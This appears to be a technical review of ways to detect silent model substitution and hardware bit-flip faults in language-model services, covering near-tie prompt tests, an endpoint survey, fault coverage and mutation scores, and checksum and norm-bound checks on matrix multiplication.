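If an input's two answers are equally likely, three tries show both of them 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two tries. When one input in a hundred is tied, finding a tie takes about 400 requests with two tries per input, slightly fewer with three and about 456 with four. Three tries are less likely to detect uneven ties. An input that gives its rarer answer 10% of the time shows both answers in three tries only 27% of the time.

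The simplest form of the test raises an alarm if either set of replies contains an answer that the other lacks. It needs more than a handful of later replies, because on a healthy service with an even tie, three replies are all the same 25% of the time. With five inputs, this would cause a false alarm in 76% of tests. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead compute the total variation between the recorded and new answers for each input and average it over the inputs. If the new answers to each of the five inputs contain only one of the two tied tokens, the average is 0.5, which chance alone produces in about one test in a thousand.

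### Results on altered models

Chauvin and colleagues tested B3IT on nine models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. For the altered versions, they used TinyChange, the benchmark they had introduced with Log Probability Tracking. They mixed the test requests with simulated traffic from other users. Of 20,000 short prompts per model, 105 to 1,182 (0.5% to 6%) were near-tied. One model, OLMo 2 7B, began every reply with the same token, so they compared the second token instead.

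They settled on five inputs, with 50 recorded replies each and three new replies per test. Sending five inputs ten times each worked better than sending one input 50 times.

With this setup, the AUC was 0.9, and hourly tests cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, the best of the other methods that use only text, reached 0.61 at the same cost when run at temperature zero, and reaching 0.88 cost $67 a year. Log Probability Tracking was still slightly better, but it needs log probabilities, which most services don't return. B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning.

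These versions include smaller changes than the original benchmark did. The smallest removal takes out about one weight in a million, which is still about 500 weights in the smallest model. None of the changes alters only one weight.

### The survey of 131 services

Chauvin and colleagues then looked for near-tied inputs on 131 commercial endpoints covering 78 models from 34 providers. They chose mainly cheap endpoints, with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the results may not hold for the most expensive models.

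| Search | Endpoints with at least one near-tied input | With at least five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts | 95 (73%) | 86 (66%) |
| 2,000 prompts | 99 (76%) | 90 (69%) |
| 2,000 prompts, including endpoints that must reason before answering | 102 (78%) | 91 (69%) |

The search failed on 29 endpoints. Two of these, OpenAI's gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, reason before they answer and hide the reasoning, so the tester never sees the first token. For most of the others, 6,000 requests produced no input at which two next tokens were nearly tied.

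The same model could have many near-tied inputs at one provider and none at another. For Llama 3.1 8B, Novita's endpoint had 11 within 852 requests, while those of Cerebras and SambaNova had none in 6,000. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 19 on Google's Vertex AI and none on its AI Studio. Whether an input is near-tied therefore seems to depend on the server as well as the model. An input's odds of being near-tied on one endpoint were 2.4 times as high if it was near-tied on another endpoint with the same model, but only 1.07 times as high if the other endpoint had a different model.

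Before this survey, they had searched a different set of 93 endpoints and found near-tied inputs on 53. They tested these 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and saw eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one, the replacement of a Mistral model by a newer and larger one. The other seven are unconfirmed, so the false-alarm rate in real use is unknown. At these endpoints' prices, hourly tests would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint, and the initial search and recording cost less than a cent.

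### Numerical noise also moves a tie

The theory treats the choice between tied tokens as a random draw. Greedy decoding at temperature zero makes no random draw, so a service that gives two answers for the same input must be computing slightly different logits from one request to the next. In effect, B3IT relies on this numerical variation in place of the random draw. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the many ties they find to this variation and to rounding.

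Numerical noise limits the test, because a near-tie magnifies it as much as it magnifies a fault. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of healthy models. It found the variation negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1, and large only where several tokens were plausible candidates. The "noise" in the theorem is the randomness of sampling. Lowering the temperature removes this randomness but leaves the numerical noise. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) describes a service with such numerical noise as having a "background temperature" even when its nominal temperature is zero.

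*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) indicates how large such noise can be. Switching models from bfloat16 to float16 on the same hardware typically moved the logits by about 0.026. If the noise on two tied logits is independent and of this size, their difference varies by about 0.037. A fault that shifts the difference by 0.01 then raises the favoured token's share from 50% to only about 61%, even at temperature zero, compared with 99.995% in the earlier table at a temperature of 0.001. Distinguishing 61% from 50% takes around 240 replies, but B3IT's routine test uses three per input.

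Their experiment also shows that output changes in the absence of a fault are strongly concentrated at near-ties. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced different text in the two formats for 59 of 100 school mathematics problems. The median gap between the top two tokens where the texts first differed was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases the bfloat16 logits were exactly equal. In replies that stayed the same, the median gap was about 5.9.

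A change in traffic can look like a fault. When Yamamoto and Matsuura varied only the composition of the batch, 11% of Qwen3-8B's programming replies and 17% of its replies to forbidden medical requests changed. Flipping the top mantissa bit of a cached value changed 13% and 17% of these replies, respectively. If a service is busy when the tester records the answers and quiet during the later test, two nearly tied tokens could switch order even though the model has not changed.

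### On a server that always computes the same way

Keeping the batch the same removes this problem, as it does in an exact-match test. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), a study of rounding noise, repeating the same computation changed none of 60 replies.

But on such a server B3IT finds no near-tied inputs at temperature zero, because each input gives the same answer all three times, however close the tie. This may be why it found none on some endpoints in the survey, although an ordinary server with little noise would look the same. A small positive temperature makes the choice of token random again, and in the survey it increased the number of endpoints where B3IT found near-tied inputs. However, it also lets in inputs with wider gaps between the top two tokens, which are less sensitive.

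An operator who has the weights can find near-ties without a blind search. They can run ordinary text through a healthy copy of the model, measure the gap between the top two tokens at every position, and cut the text just before a near-tie to make a test prompt. In tests by Du and colleagues, 0.7–1.4% of generated tokens had a gap below 0.001, so a text of 1,000 tokens would contain roughly ten. On a deterministic server, one changed answer is enough to show that something differs from the reference run.

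Such a test catches a fault only if the fault shifts a near-tie toward the second-place token. If the healthy model picks "Paris" over "London" by 0.0005, a fault that raises "Paris" relative to "London" does not change the answer. If a fault is equally likely to shift each of ten near-ties in either direction, independently, the chance that it widens all ten gaps is about one in a thousand. If the operator can also read the logits, near-ties are unnecessary, because on a deterministic server any change in a logit is evidence of a fault.

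Running the test in 32-bit arithmetic would also remove most of the noise. It could still reveal a corrupted stored weight, but not a defect in circuits that only the 16-bit kernels use.

### Why one bad weight can leave a tie alone

By the theorem, almost every direction of change breaks an exact tie. But a fault in one weight is a change along a single axis, and the axes are a negligible share of all directions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a fault will break the tie.

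Faults in the head are an exception, because each of its weights affects only one token's logit. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a random fault in the head has one chance in 75,000 of affecting either of two tied tokens. Any other fault in the head leaves the tie unchanged, unless it is large enough to raise a third token's logit above theirs. Covering every row of the head with two-token ties would take at least 75,000 inputs, whereas comparing all the logits could cover every row with a few inputs. A fault in an embedding row that the input never uses, or in an expert that the router never selects, also leaves the tie unchanged.

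A fault deeper in a dense model usually reaches all the logits, but rounding can remove its effect. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the head computes logits of 20.01 and 20.05 for two tokens and then rounds them to bfloat16, both become 20 and the tokens tie. A fault that raises the second logit to 20.06 leaves them tied, because anything below 20.0625 still rounds to 20. At 20.07, the logit rounds up to 20.125 and the tie breaks. With rounded logits, an arbitrarily small change doesn't always break a tie, contrary to the theorem.

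Averaging over inputs is also poorly suited to detecting a single bad weight. Fine-tuning probably disturbs all five ties, but a bad weight may break just one, which raises the average only slightly. The tester can check each tie separately, but this takes more requests. For the fleet of 10,000 machines, with its limit of 0.000005 false alarms per test, each of the five ties would need 21 replies, assuming that the answers are independent and evenly split.

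Yamamoto and Matsuura's cache experiments provide the best evidence that near-ties respond to real bit flips. For each reply, they measured the smallest gap between the top two tokens at any step and tested how well it predicted whether a flip would change the reply. On three of their four tasks, this gap was a better predictor than whether the model's sampled answers were sometimes wrong. The exception was MMLU-Pro, where nearly every reply changed under some flip. However, they flipped bits in cached values, and the near-ties occurred somewhere in ordinary replies. Nobody appears to have tested a set of near-tied prompts against single corrupted weights.

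### What an injection experiment would have to measure

The basic measurement is how far each fault shifts the gap between the two nearly tied tokens, before and after rounding. The experimenter would compare this with the shift in healthy runs when only the batch changes. If a fault shifts the gap by less than this normal variation, it can't be detected from only a few replies, even if it changes the answer in one run.

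The near-tied prompts also need to be compared with ordinary prompts of the same length, using the same number of requests, to see whether the ties help reveal faults. The comparison has to separate the bit positions, because flips in the top exponent bit, which caused the most silent corruption in the experiments by Chai and colleagues, would dominate an average over all bits. Both kinds of prompt may reveal those flips equally well, but near-ties could help reveal flips in the mantissa bits and the low exponent bits.

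The experimenter should keep each corrupted weight in place while running the whole set of prompts, to see whether some near-tied prompts reveal faults that others miss. Results that share a fault or a prompt are not independent, so ordinary error bars are too narrow. Yamamoto and Matsuura dealt with this by resampling both the flipped positions and the questions when computing their intervals.

It would also help to record whether the same faults make the model's answers worse. In the cache experiments, a small gap predicted that a reply would change, but answers got worse mostly on questions that the healthy model already sometimes got wrong. Near-tied prompts might therefore be best at finding faults that seldom do harm. An operator may still want to know about these faults, because reloading the weights is easy and the damage on other prompts is unknown.

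### What a single output token can't reach

B3IT compares only the first output token, and the theory behind it covers only that token. Like any test that generates a single token, it never reaches the decode stage. Its prompts are also very short, and a one-token prompt fills only a handful of cache entries, even with the few formatting tokens that a service adds. B3IT would therefore miss a damaged cache entry in a long system prompt, or an attention kernel that fails only on long contexts.

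Testing at near-ties in the middle of a long text uses more of the cache. But if the tester sends that text as a prompt, the server processes it in prefill, so the decode kernels still don't run. To test the decode kernels, the tester has to make the server process the fixed text one token at a time, as in a forced replay, and read the server's prediction wherever the healthy model has a near-tie.

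## Measuring test prompts by the injected faults they reveal

Random prompts, benchmark questions, gradient-built prompts and near-tied inputs can all reveal faults. To find out which kind reveals the most, a tester can inject faults into copies of a model, run each set of prompts on every copy, and count the copies whose output differs from the reference run.

### Fault coverage and mutation score

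The result of this count is the fault coverage of a set of prompts:

fault coverage = injected faults that at least one prompt reveals / all injected faults

Software testers have long done the same with ordinary programs, in what they call mutation testing. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) describes it as a fault-injection technique. A tool creates a mutant by making a small change to a program, such as turning "x equals y" into "x does not equal y". A test kills the mutant if the mutant's output differs from the original program's; otherwise the mutant survives.

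Each damaged copy of a language model is a mutant, and the mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Some definitions, including the one in *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), leave out equivalent mutants, which no test can distinguish from the original. If 50 prompts kill 140 of 200 mutants and 20 of the survivors are equivalent, the fault coverage is 140/200, or 70%, and the mutation score without the equivalent mutants is 140/180, or 78%.

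### What has to accompany the percentage

Neither number is very informative without the list of injected faults. *TrainSDC* (2026) illustrates this, although it tested a detector that checks internal values during training, not test prompts. With Llama 3.2 1B, the detector caught 43% of the faults that corrupted 10 numbers, 84% of those that corrupted 1,000, and 86% of those that corrupted 100,000. The overall rate of 71% averages equal numbers of faults of each size. If most real faults corrupt only a few numbers, the detector will catch a much smaller share of them.

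The sampling rule matters for the same reason. Suppose a set of prompts reveals every flip in the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight and no other flip. Its coverage is 100% if the experimenter flips only that bit, and 6% if the bits are picked at random. For every prompt, Altenbernd and colleagues injected a fault in prefill and another in decode at each of four sizes, from 1 to 256 flipped bits, for a total of 8,000 runs per model, dataset and method. This design allows a fair comparison between sizes, but averaging over all the runs would treat 256-bit faults as if they were as common as single-bit faults.

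Whether a fault counts as revealed depends on how outputs are compared. *BitFlipScope* (2025), which locates flipped bits in language models, measures both accuracy on the MMLU benchmark and the probability of the correct answer. A fault can lower that probability without changing any answers, so the same prompts reveal more faults when probability is measured. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of bugs in AI-written programs, separates the faults that tests trigger from those they detect, because a test with the wrong expected result can trigger a bug and still pass.

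A high fault coverage figure needs to be reported with a false-alarm rate measured under the same conditions, because a test that raises an alarm on every machine, healthy or faulty, has 100% coverage. Ordinary variation can also cause false alarms. If it changes 1% of a healthy model's replies, a set of 299 prompts will show at least one difference on 95% of healthy machines.

*Benchmarking Methodology for Output Behavior Fault Detection* (Gaikwad, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for systems that monitor language-model services. It is an individual's draft in the format of an internet standard. Testers must declare in advance what counts as a detection, and report the number of faults injected, the number detected and the size of the faults. They must look for false alarms for at least as long as they spend injecting faults. They also may not compare two results if the requests, the load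 or the setup differed.

### Faults that no valid input reveals

A valid input is one that the service accepts, so the service's input restrictions limit which faults a test can reveal. GPT-2, for example, stores a separate vector for each of 1,024 positions in the text. If an operator caps the text at 512 tokens, no valid input can reveal a fault in the vectors for later positions.

Other faults have no effect because the mathematics cancels them. GPT-2 adds the same learned vector b, the key bias, to every key in an attention head. The score for token j is, apart from a constant factor,

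q · (kⱼ + b) = q · kⱼ + q · b

If a fault changes b by Δ, every token's score changes by the same amount, q · Δ. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so attention doesn't change. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0 give proportions of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do scores of 2.3 and 1.3. Only rounding can change attention, unless q · Δ is far larger than the original scores.

This cancellation requires every key to contain the same bias. If the bit flips halfway through a reply, the cached keys contain the old bias and the new keys contain the faulty one, so the fault can change the output. The fault can also change the output in models that add the bias and then rotate each key according to its position. One test may therefore easily reveal a flipped bit that another test cannot.

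Proofs like this are available for only a few faults. For the rest, the tester knows only that no prompt has revealed the fault so far. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰³ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so the tester cannot try them all.

An accurate report would therefore count separately the faults that were revealed, the faults proven impossible to reveal, and the unexplained survivors. Suppose a tester injects 1,000 faults, reveals 700, proves that 50 can't be revealed, and can't explain the other 250. The mutation score is 700/950, or 74%, if all the survivors can be revealed, and 100% if none of them can. Without further work, the tester knows only that the true score lies somewhere in that range.

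Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *MuFF*, use a practical substitute for proof that they took from an older tool, DeepCrime. They count a mutant as killable only if the model's training data kills it:

score = mutants killed by both the test set and the training data / mutants killed by the training data

In one example, a mutation adds noise to part of the training data. The training data kills every mutant with noise in at least 30% of the data, but the test set kills only those with noise in at least 50%. The test set's score is therefore (1.0 − 0.5)/(1.0 − 0.3), or 0.71.

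For a language model, a large pool of ordinary prompts could replace the training data in the formula. But this would undervalue crafted prompts, because the formula would not count faults that the pool misses, and finding those faults is the main reason to craft prompts.

### How many prompts and how many faults

The formula for repeated uses of an intermittent defect also applies to repeated prompts. If each prompt independently reveals a certain fault with probability p, a 95% chance of revealing it takes k prompts, where

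k ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

| Chance that one prompt reveals the fault | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

The probability p is specific to one fault and one source of prompts, so an average over faults can't replace it. Suppose half the faults have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.01, but 299 prompts will reveal only about half the faults, and more prompts from the same source won't reveal those with p = 0. For example, a corrupted embedding row for a token that never occurs in ordinary text has p = 0 when the prompts are ordinary text.

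The independence assumption also fails if the prompts are variations on one template. They may all leave the same experts unused, in which case a hundred of them would reveal few more faults than one.

A similar calculation gives the number of faults. Suppose a test set reveals all of n faults that the tester drew at random. If the set misses a share m of all faults, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the missed share:

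m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 faults, the bound is 1%. Gaikwad's draft requires at least 20 trials for each kind and size of fault. A detector that catches all 20 could still miss 14% of such faults. If one of n faults escapes, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The bound applies only to the population from which the tester drew the faults, and only if the tester chose the prompts beforehand. It limits the share of faults that escape, so the number can still be large. If the prompts reveal all 1,000 randomly chosen bit flips in a model with seven billion 16-bit weights, up to 0.3% of all flips, or about 336 million, could still escape. These could include some of the rare flips that ruin a model, like the ones Liu and Chen found in OPT-125M.

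### Choosing a small set of prompts

Once the tester has recorded which prompts reveal which faults, many prompts turn out to be redundant. The greedy method picks the prompt that reveals the most faults, then repeatedly adds the one that reveals the most of those still missing. Here is an example with four prompts and six faults:

| Prompt | Fault 1 | Fault 2 | Fault 3 | Fault 4 | Fault 5 | Fault 6 |
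|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| B | yes | yes | – | – | yes | – |
| C | – | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| D | – | – | – | – | yes | – |

The greedy method starts with A, which reveals four faults. No single prompt reveals both remaining faults, 5 and 6, so it adds B and then C. (It could equally have added D instead of B.) These three prompts reveal all six faults, but B and C would do so without A.

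Finding the smallest set is easy with four prompts but impractical with thousands. The greedy method is a reasonable compromise because a standard theorem guarantees that its first k prompts reveal at least 63% as many faults as the best possible k prompts. In this example, its first two prompts reveal five of the six faults.

The tester chose the prompts in the reduced set to fit these six faults, so the set's coverage on them is a biased estimate of its coverage on others. Prompt D looks useless in the table but might be the only one that reveals a seventh fault. The tester should therefore measure the final coverage on newly drawn faults.

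Results also depend partly on chance when several selections are equally good. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* therefore builds 100 test suites per criterion. For each suite, it tries tests in random order, keeps those that increase coverage, and stops when the suite covers as much as the full pool. It then reports the average number of bugs that the 100 suites trigger and detect.

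### Comparing input generators on image classifiers

In *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Dunn, Pouget and colleagues injected faults to compare ways of generating test images. Their faults were learned biases rather than flipped bits. For example, they retrained a classifier on a few hundred images, some deliberately mislabelled, so that it told palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. They made eight such classifiers, each with a different bias.

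Their method starts with a generative network's image of, say, a palace. It then adjusts the network's internal values until the classifier mistakes the new image for a castle. If the sky has become noticeably cloudier, the image has revealed the bias. They made 200 images per classifier and judged them by eye.

The share of images that revealed the bias ranged from 9% (pens and screwdrivers told apart by the direction they sloped) to 94% (mountains and volcanoes told apart by colour saturation). All eight biases showed up in some images, so fault coverage was 100%. Even at 9% per image, 32 independent images would give a 95% chance of revealing the bias.

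Dunn and colleagues put the figure for existing methods at 0%. They argue that these methods change each pixel imperceptibly and so can't turn a clear sky cloudy, but they didn't test this on the eight classifiers. The argument is convincing for the sky, but it depends on the chosen biases involving visible features. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, which would require judging images made the same way for a classifier without the bias. Some skies may turn cloudy anyway, because real castles and palaces could differ in how cloudy their skies are.

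A separate comparison used ordinary classifiers. Two classifiers hardened against small pixel changes correctly labelled 53–56% of the pixel-level test images made for another model, EfficientNet-B4, but only 24–27% of the images made by the new method. The two methods therefore seem to find different weaknesses.

### Mutants made by changing weights

MuFF mutates a trained network directly, which is closer to a memory fault. One of its operators picks a random 5% of the weights and shrinks each by a factor λ:

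w′ = w · (1 − λ)

A binary search then looks for the smallest λ at which the training data still kills the mutant. Kim and colleagues repeat each mutation on 20 separately trained copies of the network and count a kill only if the change in accuracy is statistically significant and large enough. Repetition matters because applying one operator of an older tool, DeepMutation++, twice to the same digit classifier gave mutants whose accuracy differed by 44 percentage points.

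They rate mutants by how well they separate a strong test set from a weak one:

sensitivity = (score of strong set − score of weak set) / score of strong set

For the two classifiers they studied, the weak set is the strong set without the inputs on which the model has low confidence. Averages over each tool's operators were:

| Network | MuFF | DeepMutation++ | DeepCrime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 20% | 85% |
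| Speaker recognition | 92% | 7% | 47% |
| Gaze direction | 29% | 1% | 26% |
| Steering angle | 89% | 40% | 50% |

For digits, the full test set killed mutants that the confidently classified images alone did not. The low-confidence images made the difference, which supports the idea behind near-tied prompts. But the search targets mutants that are barely killable, and Kim and colleagues count sensitivity as 100% whenever it finds suitable mutants with the strong set but not with the weak one. The mutations also change 5% of the weights, in small networks that process images or sound.

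Drastic mutants are of little use for comparing test sets, because almost any input detects them. Flips in the top exponent bit are of little use for comparing prompts for the same reason.

A mutant can also be hard to kill yet fail on different inputs from a real fault, in which case it may favour the wrong prompts. Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, measure this overlap. For each input t, they compute the share of trained copies in which the mutant spoils a correct answer, P_M(t), and the same share for the real fault, P_R(t). The similarity is

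Σₜ min(P_M(t), P_R(t)) / Σₜ max(P_M(t), P_R(t))

If the shares for three inputs are 0.4, 0 and 0.2 for the mutant and 0.2 each for the real fault, the similarity is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

TensorMutation learns how programming mistakes, such as a wrong learning rate, change a network's final weights. After training on pairs of healthy and mutated networks, it can apply a similar change to a new network without retraining that network. On 12 small classifiers with real programming mistakes, the median similarity was 0.181 for TensorMutation, 0.130 for DeepCrime and 0.058 for DeepMutation++. Random weight changes of the same size as TensorMutation's reached 0.117. Only TensorMutation's advantage over DeepMutation++ was statistically significant.

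All of these values are low. A test set tuned on any of these mutants could easily miss the inputs that reveal the real faults, and Ahmed and colleagues don't claim that their mutants measure the quality of a test set. The real faults were programming errors in training, so the numbers don't apply to hardware faults. The random control would be just as useful for hardware faults, though, because it shows how much of the overlap comes from the size of the damage alone.

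### Searching for damaging faults

*RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2026) reports a "fault coverage" of 91.7% on language models, but does not use the term as a measure of test prompts. Its method searches for the smallest set of flipped bits that ruins a model, so that chip designers know which parts of memory to protect.

The method ranks all weights by their size and by how strongly they affect the model's loss, then keeps the highest-ranked ones. A reinforcement-learning program adds weights to a list or removes them, flips the top bit of each listed weight, and measures accuracy on a fixed benchmark. (As printed, the algorithm can't record a best result, because it starts the best reward at minus infinity and updates it only when a lower one appears. The software they ran presumably differs.)

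| Model, with 8-bit weights | Accuracy before | Bits flipped, on average | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 30.5% | 5.1 | 0.34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.9% | 5.3 | 0.18% |
| DeepSeek-V2 7B | 71.3% | 5.8 | 0.22% |

Khalil and colleagues call a fault scenario critical if it cuts accuracy by more than 90%, and they define coverage as the share of critical scenarios that a search finds within 1,000 CPU hours. RIFT reached 91.7% coverage in 187 hours, while random injection reached 65.3% in the full 1,000. It is unclear how anyone could know the total number of critical scenarios, since they estimate that an eight-billion-parameter model has about 10⁵⁰ combinations of five bits. RIFT's 847 "test vectors" are sets of faults, and the benchmark questions stay the same throughout.

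These faults would not help much in comparing prompts. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so a model that scores 0.2% has probably stopped producing usable answers, which almost any prompt would reveal.

### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have run random, benchmark, search-based and gradient-built prompts on the same language models with the same injected bit flips. The closest are the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues, which test several detection methods on models altered by fine-tuning, adding noise or removing weights.

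Chauvin and colleagues report the smallest fraction of weights whose removal each method reliably detects, with an AUC of at least 0.9. Model Equality Testing, which uses prompts from Wikipedia, detects removal only when half the weights are gone. Algebra questions from MMLU detect the removal of about one weight in 16. Tracking the log probabilities after the prompt "x" detects the removal of one weight in a thousand, the smallest removal tested.

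The first two methods in this ranking compare generated text and the third compares log probabilities, so the ranking doesn't show that "x" is a better prompt than an algebra question. Changing the prompt within the log-probability test hardly changed the results.

The second paper, on B3IT, has the same limitation. Near-tied inputs did much better than the Wikipedia prompts at equal cost, but the two methods also differ in reply length and in the statistic they compute. Chauvin and colleagues leave ESF and TRAP, two methods that build prompts from a model's internals, out of the comparison because they require the weights.

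A fair comparison would leave each fault in place while all four sets of prompts run, with the same number of tokens and the same comparison rule for each set. Using the same faults for every set also greatly reduces the number of faults needed. Suppose one set reveals 55% of faults and another 50%, with 8% of faults revealed only by the first and 3% only by the second. With shared faults, an experiment would need about 340 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With separately drawn faults, it would need about 1,560 for each set.

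## Checks inside the computation compared with test prompts

An operator who has the weights can check them without running any prompts. A hash function turns any sequence of bytes into a short number called a digest, and changing even one bit almost certainly changes the digest. The operator computes a digest from a good copy of the weights and later compares it with the digest of the weights in GPU memory.

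Hashing the stored weights is a better way to find a flipped bit in them than any test prompt. A hash detects a flip in the lowest mantissa bit as reliably as one in the top exponent bit, and it covers the embedding rows of rare tokens and the experts that the router never selects. It has to read every weight, but so does each decode step of a dense model, so a program that hashed the weights as fast as memory could supply them would take about as long as generating one token.

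### What a hash misses

A hash of the model file on disk can't detect a bit that later flips in GPU memory. *SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same limitation in chips that authenticate a model only when they load it. Its design embeds small keyed checks in the quantized weights, activations and KV cache, so the chip can verify data during inference. In 4-bit models, these checks raised perplexity by less than 0.4% on average. They slowed the reading of a small Qwen model's weights by 0.41%, compared with 1.95% for an older kind of check, but the checking circuit was 28% larger.

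A weight hash also can't detect wrong arithmetic or a wrong kernel. A GPU with a defective multiplier can have correct weights in memory, and the vLLM servers that applied Gemma's sliding window to every layer had correct weights too.

Yamamoto and Matsuura extended hashing to the KV cache. Their version of vLLM computes a digest when it stores a block of a shared prompt and checks it each time a request reuses the block. If the digests differ, it discards the block and recomputes it. The check caught all 120 injected bit flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 fault-free requests. The server produced 13.80 tokens per second with the check and 13.69 without it, which is within the noise. However, the test machine's processor and GPU share memory. On most servers, each check would have to copy about 2.25 MiB per block out of the GPU, so it would slow them more.

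A bit can still flip between the check and the moment the GPU reads the block. A matching digest also shows only that the block hasn't changed since the program hashed it. If faulty arithmetic produced a wrong key, the program would hash that key and accept it at every later check.

### A checksum row in a 2×2 product

Algorithm-based fault tolerance checks the arithmetic itself. It relies on a property of matrix multiplication:

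(sum of the rows of A) × B = sum of the rows of A × B

Let A hold the activations of two tokens, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B hold the weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The program adds the rows of A to get a checksum row, (4, 6), and multiplies it by B along with the others. In the last column of this table, a fault has changed one entry of the product from 50 to 58:

| | Correct product | Faulty product |
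|---|---|---|
| Row (1, 2) × B | (19, 22) | (19, 22) |
| Row (3, 4) × B | (43, 50) | (43, 58) |
| Checksum row (4, 6) × B | (62, 72) | (62, 72) |
| Sum of the first two results | (62, 72) | (62, 80) |

The sums disagree by 8 in the second column, so the wrong entry is there. To find its row, the program uses another checksum that counts the second row twice: (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (7, 10). Multiplying this by B gives 122 in the second column, but the faulty product gives 22 + 2 × 58 = 138, a difference of 16. Since 16/8 = 2, the error is in the second row, and subtracting 8 from 58 restores the correct value of 50. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes this kind of repair, which works if the sum contains only one wrong entry.

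The checksum row doesn't catch a weight that was already wrong. Suppose a bit flip changes the 8 in B to 9 before the multiplication. The product is then (19, 24) and (43, 54), and the checksum row gives (62, 78), which matches the column sums because the GPU multiplied the corrupted matrix correctly.

Summing the weights in advance solves this problem. The rows of the healthy B add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these sums gives 41 and 93. The rows of the product computed with the bad weight add up to 43 and 97 instead, so the check detects the fault. A checksum can therefore find a corrupted weight only if the program computed the sums before the corruption.

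### Why rounding forces a tolerance

Real activations and weights are not small whole numbers, so the two sums rarely agree exactly. Suppose the correct entries in one column are 19.05 and 43.10, and the checksum is 62.15. Bfloat16 stores the entries as 19.0 and 43.0, which add up to 62.0. The difference of 0.15 comes from rounding alone. The program has to tolerate a difference of at least that size, so it will miss any fault that changes the sum by less.

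V-ABFT calculates a tolerance for each row from the data. If the numbers in both matrices average zero, its formula reduces to

T = 2.5 · e · √N · σ_A · √(Σₖ σₖ²)

where N is the number of columns in B, σ_A is the standard deviation of the row of A, and σₖ is that of row k of B. The constant e is the largest relative rounding error measured on the hardware, about 0.008 for bfloat16. If B has 1,024 rows and 256 columns and all the standard deviations are 1, T is about 10, while a typical entry of the product is about 32. To save time, V-ABFT estimates the standard deviations from each row's mean, largest value and smallest value. For bell-shaped data, this makes the tolerance several times larger still.

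With a tolerance this wide, a fault that merely doubles or halves one entry usually goes unnoticed. The detection rates for random matrices of this size show the effect:

| Flipped exponent bit in bfloat16 | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01% |
| Second lowest | 36.70% |
| Third lowest | 73.48% |
| Fourth lowest | 99.99% |
| Any higher bit | 100% |

Larger matrices require wider tolerances. With 4,096 rows and columns, the detection rate for the third-lowest bit fell to zero. The check raised no false alarms in 100,000 trials per setup, and the protected multiplication took 12% longer on average on a Huawei chip. Checking the result before the GPU rounds it to 16 bits would allow a tolerance about 1,000 times smaller, but this requires changing the kernel.

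### Norm bounds

A simpler check asks only whether each result is possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|x · y| ≤ ‖x‖ ‖y‖

so no entry of A × B can exceed the length of A's longest row times the length of B's longest column. In the 2×2 example, this limit is 5 × 10 = 50. The wrong value of 58 fails the check, but a fault that changed 19 to 27 would pass.

The limit is very loose for long vectors. For two random vectors of 4,096 numbers, it is about 64 times the size of a typical product. Even so, Altenbernd and colleagues found that the norm bound kept 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability in the four dense models they tested. They suggest that V-ABFT's tolerances may be about as loose in practice. The 99% compares the two methods and is not the share of faults that either one detects. Both caught mainly flips in the exponent and few in the mantissa.

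In the router of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, the norm bound had only 55% of V-ABFT's capability. The router produces just eight scores per token, which narrows V-ABFT's tolerance but doesn't tighten the norm bound.

Neither method raised a false alarm. Checksums slowed inference by 6–13%, while the norm bound slowed it by less than 5%, and hardly at all in the larger models. These figures exclude the time to compute the tolerances and limits. In separate measurements with unoptimized Python code, that computation took about a third as long for the norm bound as for V-ABFT.

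Both methods check one multiplication at a time. If a wrong value has already entered the KV cache, later layers can process it without any arithmetic error, so neither method detects it.

### Checking attention

Altenbernd and colleagues left the multiplications inside attention unprotected, because a fast attention kernel combines them with softmax in a single operation. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes one checksum for the whole operation. Each token's value vector gets one extra number, the sum of the others. After attention mixes the vectors, the extra number should still equal the sum of the rest.

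Comparing sums can catch errors in how attention mixes the value vectors, but not errors in the mixing proportions. Suppose the value vectors are (1, 2) and (3, 5), with sums 3 and 8, and attention mixes them in the proportions 0.7 and 0.3. The output is (1.6, 2.9), which adds up to 4.5. Mixing the two sums in the same proportions gives 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.5, so the check passes. If a fault changes the proportions to 0.6 and 0.4, both totals become 5.0 and the check still passes.

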